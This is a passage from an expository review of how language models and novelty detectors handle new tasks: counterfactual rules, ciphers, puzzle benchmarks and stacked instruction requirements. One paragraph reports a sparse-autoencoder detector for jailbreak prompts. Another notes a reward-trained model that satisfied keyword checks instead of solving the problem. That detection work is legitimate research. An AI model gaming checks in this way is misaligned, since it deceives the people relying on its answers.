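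The argument by Li and colleagues shows that uncertainty and novelty are different quantities. They can still coincide in a particular task, as they often did with the SCAN commands, where uncertainty detected many new combinations very well. In the "jump" test, training gave the models little basis for choosing the next action, so the new combinations were also hard to answer. In the example of the dog, by contrast, training had given the network features that happened to favour one label.

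Li and colleagues' argument against ensembles is harder to apply to SCAN. An ensemble measures uncertainty about which model is correct, and they point out that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited familiar data, even though new inputs still exist. When they trained a single linear layer on image embeddings, detection got worse as the training set grew. Enough data can determine every parameter of one linear layer. But repeating the SCAN training commands would never settle what "jump twice" means, so large networks with different starting points could probably keep disagreeing about it.

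Li and colleagues also tested adding a label for "anything else" as a remedy. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines learned this label from pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. For prompts, this remedy would need training examples that resemble the missing combinations.

### Detectors built on sparse autoencoders

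An ordinary embedding mixes many concepts in the same dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. If x is the activation vector for a token, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z show how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the total strength of the active features.

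The typo experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* use such an autoencoder as a detector. The reasoning is that unusual activations should be hard to reconstruct, or should need more features and rarer ones. The paper combines both signs in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often feature i was active there. An active feature with strength 1 adds about 4.6 to the score if it was active 1% of the time, but nothing if it was active half the time.

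When 20% of the words had typos, the energy score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. When 80% had typos, the energy score reached 0.999 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.982, so the energy score's advantage was larger when the change was subtler. The average energy score rose from 527.9 for the training stories to 558.0 for modern poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

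All of these are surface changes, as are the noisy speech transcripts that the paper also studies. Its experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are closer to the subject here because many jailbreaks use ordinary words in an elaborate fictional setting. Among the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some difference is to be expected, because the features were chosen for their correlation with success. A detector that used only the number of extra active features classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly. None of the experiments tests familiar parts in a new combination, a new rule in ordinary wording or a longer version of a familiar task.

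The formula suggests that new combinations could be difficult to detect, because its second term adds up the features one at a time. Suppose a feature for product reviews was active in 10% of the training data and a feature for wedding toasts in 1%. If both have strength 1, they add 2.2 and 4.6, a total of 6.8, whether the training data combined them thousands of times or never. A new combination can raise the score only if it makes the activations harder to reconstruct or activates other rare features. Some strange combinations might do so, but the score does not directly measure whether a combination is new.

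In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on new combinations of known concepts. In a simple version of their setup, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. The autoencoders often failed to identify which concepts were active in the new combinations.

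The researchers then tested which part of the autoencoder caused the gap. The encoder picks the features, and the dictionary gives each feature a direction in the activation space. They replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that works out the features afresh for every input, but this did not close the gap. When they gave the same procedure the true dictionary, it identified the concepts almost perfectly. So the main fault was in the directions the autoencoders had learned, many of which were substantially wrong.

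These failures could help or hurt a detector. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activations for a new combination poorly, the first term of the energy score will rise and the detector may flag the prompt. But if it reconstructs them well from the wrong features, the score may stay low and the list of features will misdescribe the prompt. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well the autoencoders recovered concepts, not how well they detected novelty, so it is unclear which effect would be more common.

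Another recent detector, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), uses a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. A strange input therefore can't activate more features than an ordinary one, which rules out one of the signs that *At the Edge of Understanding* relies on. A top-k detector has to use which features are active, how strong they are or how large the reconstruction error is. The paper aims to detect changes in p(y | x) as well as in p(x), but its detector could detect the maple-and-birch rule only if the few words of instruction changed the features that the model uses.

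## Familiar symbols under new rules

Nobody can list every task in the web text a model was trained on, but researchers can take a task the model does well and change one of its rules. The symbols and the general method stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model had learned something specific to the usual rule.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. They write the correct answer to an input x as f_w(x), where w stands for the conditions the task assumes, such as the use of base 10 in arithmetic. Their counterfactual tasks change w, whereas most tests of generalisation change x.

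For example, 27 + 34 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, and its second column counts nines instead of tens. The right-hand column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. We can check this by converting to base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 31. Their sum is 56, which is six nines and two.

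In their prompt, Wu and colleagues name the base, list its digits and ask for the sum. Going from base 10 to base 9 changes one number in the instruction and removes one digit from the list.

A model might get such a sum wrong because it ignored the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that has a different answer under the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked for the number after a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10, but 20 in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on two-digit sums and on this check.

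| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 passed the base-9 comprehension check 90% of the time but got only 23.4% of the sums right, so misunderstanding the instruction can't explain most of the errors. Wu and colleagues kept only base-9 sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so all of them involve a carry. Some of the base-10 sums don't, which makes the base-9 set harder in that respect. But GPT-4 could evidently carry, since it made no mistakes in base 10 when it gave only the answer. Sixteen solved examples in the prompt closed most of the gap between the two bases, although the improvement was levelling off by then.

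The pattern was similar in other tasks. In chess, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked GPT-4 whether a short opening was legal. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet it always named the new starting squares correctly. In a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

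The drop was smaller for logic puzzles with premises that contradict common sense, from 98.8% to 82.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could have swapped the odd words for sensible ones and then solved the ordinary puzzle, a shortcut that doesn't work for base 9.

Any of these rules may appear in the training data. Web pages about number bases exist, and Wu and colleagues say they only wanted conditions that differ from the usual ones. Their tasks are therefore rare in web text, but may not have task-level novelty in the strict sense. If a model does this badly on rare rules, it could do worse on rules that are absent from its training data.

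### The task, the input and the output

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) looks for the source of such failures in how models are trained, which is to predict the next word of web text. It predicts that three probabilities affect accuracy, even in tasks with exactly one right answer. Task probability is the chance that a random piece of text contains an example of the task. Input probability is how likely the text given to the model is, and output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.

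Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar is known for using a shift of 3. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt always named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% correctly with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Larger shifts were therefore not consistently harder, since GPT-4 did much better with shifts of 3 and 13 than with a shift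 of 2.

To vary the probability of the output, the researchers replaced some words of the news sentences with unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make a third, even less likely set. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but 13% of the shuffled ones. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the same cipher, its accuracy was 21% for the original sentences and 11% for the shuffled ones.

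McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the output with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the last factor should not matter. But a model's estimate of the first factor is imperfect. Suppose it estimates that the correct sentence is 50 times more likely than a certain wrong one to produce the coded text, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then comes out twice as probable as the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave in a similar way, not that they carry out this calculation.

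GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is good English, so a detector that scores the answer's perplexity might miss the error, as one did with some of the useless news summaries. McCoy and colleagues did not test any detectors.

### Rare tasks in ordinary prompts

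The probability of a task can be very different from the probability of the prompt that asks for it. A prompt asking for a word made from the second letters of a list of words is almost identical to one asking for the first letters, and "first" and "second" are both common words. But web text is full of acronyms made from first letters, and people almost never make them from second letters. GPT-4 got 76% of the first-letter acronyms right and 3% of the second-letter ones.

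We can estimate how little of this would show up in the perplexity of the prompt. McCoy and colleagues found that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. Suppose that the model's predictions fully reflect this, so that "12" gets a hundredth of the probability of "13" at that point in the instruction. If the prompt has 100 tokens and the others keep their probabilities, the perplexity is multiplied by

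100^(1/100) ≈ 1.047

which is an increase of less than 5%. Even that is probably too high, because "12" also appears in many instructions that have nothing to do with ciphers.

### A reasoning model on the same tasks

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason in a long chain of thought before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they found that the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. o1 got 100% of acronyms right when forming them from the words' first letters and 99.9% when using the second letters.

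The gap came back on harder tasks. In one test, o1 had to sort lists of words that all began with the letter i, which required comparing later letters. It did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In another, it decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12. The two shifts were about equally easy when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but the shift of 12 was harder when the sentence was unlikely. Cipher accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the hidden sentence was, ranging from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

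OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more of these tokens on the rare version of the task than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. Token counts could therefore help identify some rare tasks that a model still gets right. They would be unreliable, because o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both versions of the other three tasks. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was an unlikely text, so a long chain of thought may come from a common task with an unlikely answer.

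### Rearranged alphabets

Researchers have argued for several years about whether failures under new rules show a lack of reasoning. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3 and 57 university students on letter-string puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The paper treated GPT-3's success on these and other puzzles as evidence that it could reason by analogy.

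Web text contains many alphabetical sequences, so GPT-3 may have relied on similar material in its training data. To test this, *Response* (2023) used an invented alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. It concluded that the evidence might not support the original claims about GPT-3. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and three GPT models puzzles with rearranged alphabets and with alphabets made of symbols. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Like Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell included comprehension checks, one of which was to name the letter that follows a given letter in the new alphabet.

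In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend the original claim against two critiques of this kind. They argue that the altered puzzles require a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and that models failed because they count badly, not because they couldn't find the analogy. They also present evidence that language models can solve the altered puzzles.

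Suppose the new alphabet begins "m t a k q e". If "m t a k" changes to "m t a q", then "t a k q" should change to "t a k e". A model might correctly infer that the last letter moves one place along but still give the wrong letter because it lost its place in the list. With the ordinary alphabet, it can recall that m follows l without consulting a list. A rule that moves the letter two places gives the model more chances to make this mistake.

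The comprehension check only partly answers this objection. A model that can name the next letter when that is the whole task may still make mistakes when it also has to work out the rule and apply it to a new string. If counting does explain the failures, the claim about analogies may still be true, but the model's answer is still wrong for someone who needs the puzzle solved.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

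The dispute is hard to settle because a new rule often makes a task harder as well as less familiar. Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. To find a note in a well-known tune in an unusual key, a model might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one.

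The best evidence comes from pairs of tasks that require almost the same thing but differ in how common they are. Reverse alphabetical order might be harder than alphabetical order just because working backwards is hard. McCoy and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 sort numbers as well as words. The table shows how often each order is mentioned in C4 and GPT-4's accuracy.

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
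|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80% |

Reversing the order made a large difference for words, where one order is about 150 times as common as the other, but almost none for numbers, where both orders are common.

Pig Latin, a word game, allows an even closer comparison. Players move the consonants at the start of a word to the end and add "ay", so "pig" becomes "igpay". For words that begin with a vowel, they add "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay", depending on the version. GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these four versions ranged from 23% to 42%. It was higher for versions that are more common in web text, even though adding "hay" seems unlikely to be much harder than adding "way".

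Results for different number bases support the same conclusion. When GPT-4 gave only the answer, it did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers use 8 and 16 more often.

Counting could still matter despite these comparisons. A model that has seen many examples of a shift of 3 may have memorised which letter stands for which, but have to count through the alphabet for a shift of 2 because it is rarer. Both sides of the letter-string dispute may then be partly right, since an unfamiliar alphabet prevents the model from using memorised answers and exposes an existing weakness in counting. The results for o1 are consistent with this, because a long chain of thought gives a model room to count.

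### Puzzle games without instructions

The tasks so far state the new rule in the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, designed the games to be unfamiliar, but people without special preparation could solve all of them.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a player finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula at launch squared the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that took 100 actions on a level where the human baseline was 10 would score 1% for it. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved some levels very inefficiently.

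When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, as The Decoder reported. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game, and the Standard one gives every company's models the same simple interface.

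Some of the early failure had little to do with novelty. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% on the same set of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. The game was just as unfamiliar to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but it solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use what it had already worked out.

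Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a later score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special setup.

The games may also have become less novel. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no proof that it did, but on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on the benchmark. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

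Both explanations are probably partly right. The scores show that a model's failure on an unfamiliar task in March is poor evidence about what models will be able to do in September, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to a kind of task that nobody has published. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Asking the model whether a task is new

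Users can detect a problem from the model's accuracy only if they know the right answers. If they don't, they could ask the model whether the task is new to it. This might work where perplexity fails, because a model that reads "label the review maple if it mentions the price first" can compare this rule with the ways people usually sort reviews.

In an informal online experiment, nine models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated problems on a scale from 1 (mundane) to 100 (entirely outside existing human knowledge). They were told that the rating was not about difficulty. The ten ordinary problems ranged from counting the letter r in "strawberry" to graduate-level science questions. The three new problems were variations on known games and puzzles, including Battleship. Each model rated each problem ten times. The models generally gave the new problems somewhat higher ratings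 than the ordinary ones.

This is weak evidence that models can recognise novelty. There were only three new problems, and the experimenters have kept their details secret. They suspected that the problems were absent from the training data because models did badly on them. The work on mathematics problems was weakened by the same use of failure as evidence of novelty. The prompt also asked how interesting each problem was, so a high rating could reflect interest rather than novelty. The experimenters did not report how many ordinary prompts a given threshold would wrongly flag.

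A model could reliably rate new and ordinary problems differently without having access to a record of its training data. A person who had never seen that data could tell from the description that Battleship with an extra rule is a variation on a known game. The ordinary problems included standard Battleship but no popular variations, so the experiment can't show whether the models recognised new rules or just any departure from the standard ones.

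Shift ciphers and number bases would make a better test, because researchers can count how often many of them appear in public web text. If a model's self-reports track novelty, it should rate a shift of 12 as more novel than a shift of 13, and base 9 as more novel than base 8. Researchers could then check whether the ratings also predict the model's mistakes.

A model that recognises a new task when asked may still not act on that recognition. The experimenters began their work after noticing that models would confidently explain the best strategy for a new game but play it badly. To use these ratings, a developer would have to request one separately for each prompt and decide what the system should do when the rating is high.

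## Many requirements in one prompt

The ciphers and number bases in the previous section each had one unusual rule. A prompt can also be new when all of its rules are common. Suppose a user asks for a description of a dishwasher in under 80 words, with three bullet points, a question in the first line, no mention of the price and a pun at the end. A web-trained model's training data presumably contains many examples of each requirement, but perhaps none that combines all five.

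The number of such sets grows quickly. There are

100! / (5! · 95!) = 75,287,520

ways to choose five requirements from a list of 100, and about 7.5 billion prompts if each set can apply to any of 100 topics. A million random prompts from this pool would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of including a particular one.

There are so many possible sets of five requirements from a list of 100 that a given prompt is unlikely to repeat an earlier one by chance, but the training data may still contain the combination. People don't choose requirements at random. For example, they often ask for bullet points and a word limit together. Text can also satisfy requirements that nobody stated. A passage that happens to satisfy ten of the 100 requirements satisfies 252 different sets of five. Whether a set is new therefore depends on the number of possible sets, the size of the corpus and how often the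 requirements occur together.

### Combining language skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a model can combine several language skills in one short text. The researchers listed 101 skills, such as metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each prompt, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked for a text on that topic, at most k − 1 sentences long, that illustrates all the skills. The prompt defined every skill and gave an example, and the model could revise its first answer. The researchers tried some four-skill prompts themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

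An answer earns one point for each skill, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 did the main grading. Each model answered every prompt three times, and only the best result counted. In a harsher version, an answer gets no point for a skill it names, and the prompts leave out 17 skills that are common in web text. The table shows the percentage of prompts with full marks. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

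| Skills in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harsher version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 95 | 53 | 28 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 29 | 8 | – | – |

GPT-4 usually failed by missing a skill or two. On five-skill prompts, it still earned 86% of the points for skills.

An obvious objection is that GPT-4 graded its own answers. When LLaMA-2 70B did the grading, it gave full marks to 90% of its own two-skill answers, whereas GPT-4 gave full marks to 28% of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that graders favour their own model family and say that the effect was smaller for GPT models. They also asked five language researchers to grade five answers. The researchers differed from each other about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average, but five answers are too few to settle the matter. A post in *Interesting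 Research*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, makes the same objection and adds that the human graders were not experts from a range of fields.

Model graders can be much too generous when there are many requirements. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions per prompt. A model judge rated 65.7% of answers as following all ten, but a program that checked the same thing found only 21.3%. Skill-Mix can't use a program as a safeguard in this way, because a program can't check for a metaphor.

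### Whether GPT-4 had seen the combinations

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 must have done more than copy. They estimate how many passages in a training corpus combine a given set of k skills with a given topic:

expected passages = p_s^k · p_t · L

Here p_s is the average share of passages that show a given skill, p_t is the share on a given topic, and L is the number of sentences in the corpus. They sampled passages from RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, and had GPT-4 judge what each one contained. After removing the common skills, they arrived at upper estimates of 0.0144 for p_s, 0.0022 for p_t and 50 billion for L.

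With four skills, the remaining 84 skills and 100 topics allow about 193 million combinations, but the formula still gives about 4.7 passages per combination, so the number of combinations alone would have been misleading. The expected number of passages per combination falls to about 0.07 with five skills and 0.001 with six.

So the corpus could contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations. In the harsher version, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations, so even if it had solved every one in the corpus, about two-fifths of its successes would have been new. With six skills, it earned full marks on 8% of combinations and the corpus could contain only 0.1%, so nearly all of its successes would have been new.

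The argument for five skills is fragile. It assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If sets of five skills occurred together 1.8 times as often as independence implies, all of GPT-4's successes could have been in the corpus. The estimates also come from three-sentence passages, but a five-skill answer can have four sentences. If a four-sentence passage is a third more likely to show each skill and to be on the topic, the expected number rises from 0.07 to 0.38. GPT-4's training data are also secret and may be larger than RedPajama.

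The six-skill result is stronger, because copying could explain every success only if the expected number were about 80 times too low. The result would probably hold under any one of these corrections, but perhaps not under all of them together. A model could also produce a new combination from copied pieces, by stringing together a stock example of each skill. The grading penalises this only if the result goes off topic or stops making sense.

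### New kinds of requirement, and hundreds at once

Many tests use requirements that a program can check. The best known is IFEval, which has 25 kinds of requirement, such as a minimum number of words. Many leading models score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) created IFBench to test whether this skill carries over to other requirements. It has 58 new kinds, such as using twice as many statements as questions or writing every Nth word in French. They added these to user requests that they had kept out of an earlier public release of chat logs, which gave 300 prompts.

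Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Each prompt contains at most two of the benchmark's new requirements, so its novelty lies mostly in the kind of requirement rather than the combination. The requirements are new relative to those used in earlier tests and training, but nobody searched the web for them.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that passed the checks, using IFEval's requirements and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench. For one model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on prompts with up to five or six requirements helped even though the test prompts have fewer. The range of numbers used in a requirement during training also mattered. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits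 of 1 to 20 did worse than models whose training covered the tested range.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ranked Grok 4.3 first on IFBench with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Some of the increase may reflect familiarity, because the 58 requirements have been public since 2025 and developers can train on similar ones.

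IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, varies the number of requirements by having a model write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's description of the results, even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to leave out those near the end of the list, but with 500 the omissions were spread evenly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the 68% figure is probably out of date.

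The requirements in most tests differ in difficulty, so Kutomanov used only rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 such rules while still making 95% of the replacements correctly. Real prompts have fewer but more varied requirements. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and according to Kutomanov, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions.

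### Testing whether the combination is hard

Joint success falls as requirements accumulate even if they don't affect each other. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all ten

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. To do equally well with 500 requirements, it would have to meet each one 99.9% of the time. A low joint rate is therefore not enough to show that a combination is hard.

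A better test is to measure the success rate for each requirement alone, multiply the rates and compare the product with the joint rate. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time at including keywords, 73% at writing a set number of sentences, 87% at a set number of paragraphs and 88% at bullet points. The product is 55%, so a joint rate of only 30%, for example, would mean that the requirements interact.

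Two requirements in the same prompt can make each other harder to meet even if failures on them are uncorrelated. Suppose a model meets each requirement 95% of the time when it is given alone, but meets both only 60% of the time when they are given together. Multiplying the separate rates would predict about 90%. In the combined prompts, the model might meet each requirement 77.5% of the time, with independent failures, since 0.775² is about 0.60.

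This distinction matters for the largest recent test. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 requirements each. The requirements were of 36 kinds, and programs checked whether the models met them. The table shows five of the models. The middle columns are averages over all prompts, regardless of the number of requirements. The last column gives the smallest number of requirements at which the model met all of them less than half the time.

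| Model | Requirements met | Prompts with all requirements met | Number at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.7% | 11.3% | 2 |

Some of these failures have little to do with combining requirements. For example, Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens and second when the limit was 16,384.

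Across all the models, the success rate for a single requirement fell from about 72% when it appeared alone to 41% when there were eight. The models met all eight in 5.7% of prompts, whereas raising the average rate of 41% to the eighth power gives only 0.08%. Differences between models could produce a gap this large even if failures were independent. For example, if half the models met each requirement 80% of the time and the other half never did, the average rate would be 40%, but 8.4% of prompts would succeed. Multiplying success rates works only for one model and a known set of requirements.

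Vasileva therefore measured how strongly failures on pairs of requirements were correlated within each model. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two requirements always fail together. The few strong correlations were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. She concludes that the collapse comes from requirements accumulating, not from particular requirements interfering with each other.

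Her data support this for particular pairs, but the fall from 72% to 41% is an interaction in the broader sense. Prompts with more requirements did not contain harder ones on average, so each requirement must have become harder to meet when combined with others. Success fell most for requirements that a model has to track throughout the text, such as never repeating a word. Including a given word stayed fairly easy, which suggests that IFScale's results would be worse with other kinds of requirement.

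None of this shows that the novelty of the combinations caused the failures, because a prompt with more requirements is harder to satisfy and also more likely to be new. A test would have to compare common and rare combinations of the same size, built from the same parts, much as CFQ did using compound divergence. Vasileva lists the effect of novelty as a question for future work.

### Requirements that contradict each other

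Sometimes a joint success rate is low because no answer could meet all the requirements. A model may be good at avoiding the letter e and at including the word "telephone", but no answer can do both. Multiplying the two success rates would predict frequent success, but the true rate is zero. Counting such prompts as failures to combine familiar requirements would be a mistake.

Randomly chosen requirements often contradict each other. Vasileva's program for building prompts rejected about 32% of the sets of four requirements and 98% of the sets of 12. She also deliberately wrote 444 impossible prompts to see which requirement the models would give up. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one requirement banned digits and another called for numbers, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time.

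A refusal would be a sensible response to an impossible prompt, but it doesn't reliably show that a prompt is impossible. Among the prompts that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed even though all the requirements could be met, they refused about half. Refusals count as failures, so it is unclear how many of the refused prompts the models could have managed.

Requirements can also conflict with the task without making it impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. They also gave one of their trained models a problem about a flower shop's profits and several wording requirements. The model repeated the required keywords instead of solving the problem. A program that checks only the requirements could accept such an answer. When the researchers added a reward for general quality, the 8-billion-parameter model gave better answers overall,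 but its IFBench score fell from 44.6 to 30.

### What a detector would see

None of these papers reports testing a novelty detector on combined requirements, so we can only infer how well one would perform from how the scores work. Repetition may give a long list of requirements a low perplexity, as it did for the pairs of near-identical sentences. Suppose each line of an IFScale prompt has eight tokens and, after many lines, seven of them have a probability of 99% and the required word has a probability of one in 5,000. The perplexity of these lines is then about 2.9, far below that of most ordinary prose. With a handful of differently worded requirements, repetition would matter less, but averaging could still hide the few surprising tokens.

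The distance between embeddings could also be misleading. Take prompts with one requirement as the reference, and suppose that their embeddings have d dimensions, mean μ and covariance S. If a new prompt averages the embeddings of k independent requirements from the same distribution, its covariance is S/k, and its expected squared Mahalanobis distance is

E[D²] = d/k

With 100 dimensions, this is 100 for a single requirement and 10 for a set of ten. The combined prompt lies closer to the centre than a typical familiar one, so a detector that flags large distances would miss it. Real token vectors also carry context, which could still reveal some unusual combinations, though perhaps only faintly after averaging. Flagging unusually small distances might show that a prompt has many requirements, but not whether anyone has combined them before.

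Output uncertainty might work better, because it could rise where the model has trouble satisfying several requirements at once. But Vasileva found that a model often fails the same prompt repeatedly. Allowing five attempts raised the success rate only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, even though the five texts were almost always different. A detector that treats agreement between attempts as a good sign could miss many of these failures.

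The number of requirements is by itself a useful predictor of failure. Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues used only this number to predict the share of answers that would follow every instruction, with an error of about 10%, even for combinations that were not in the data used to fit the prediction. But a count gives the same forecast for a common set of ten requirements as for a set nobody has written before. When the requirements are word counts or banned letters, a developer can instead have a program check each answer, which works whether or not the combination is new.

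## Longer versions of familiar problems

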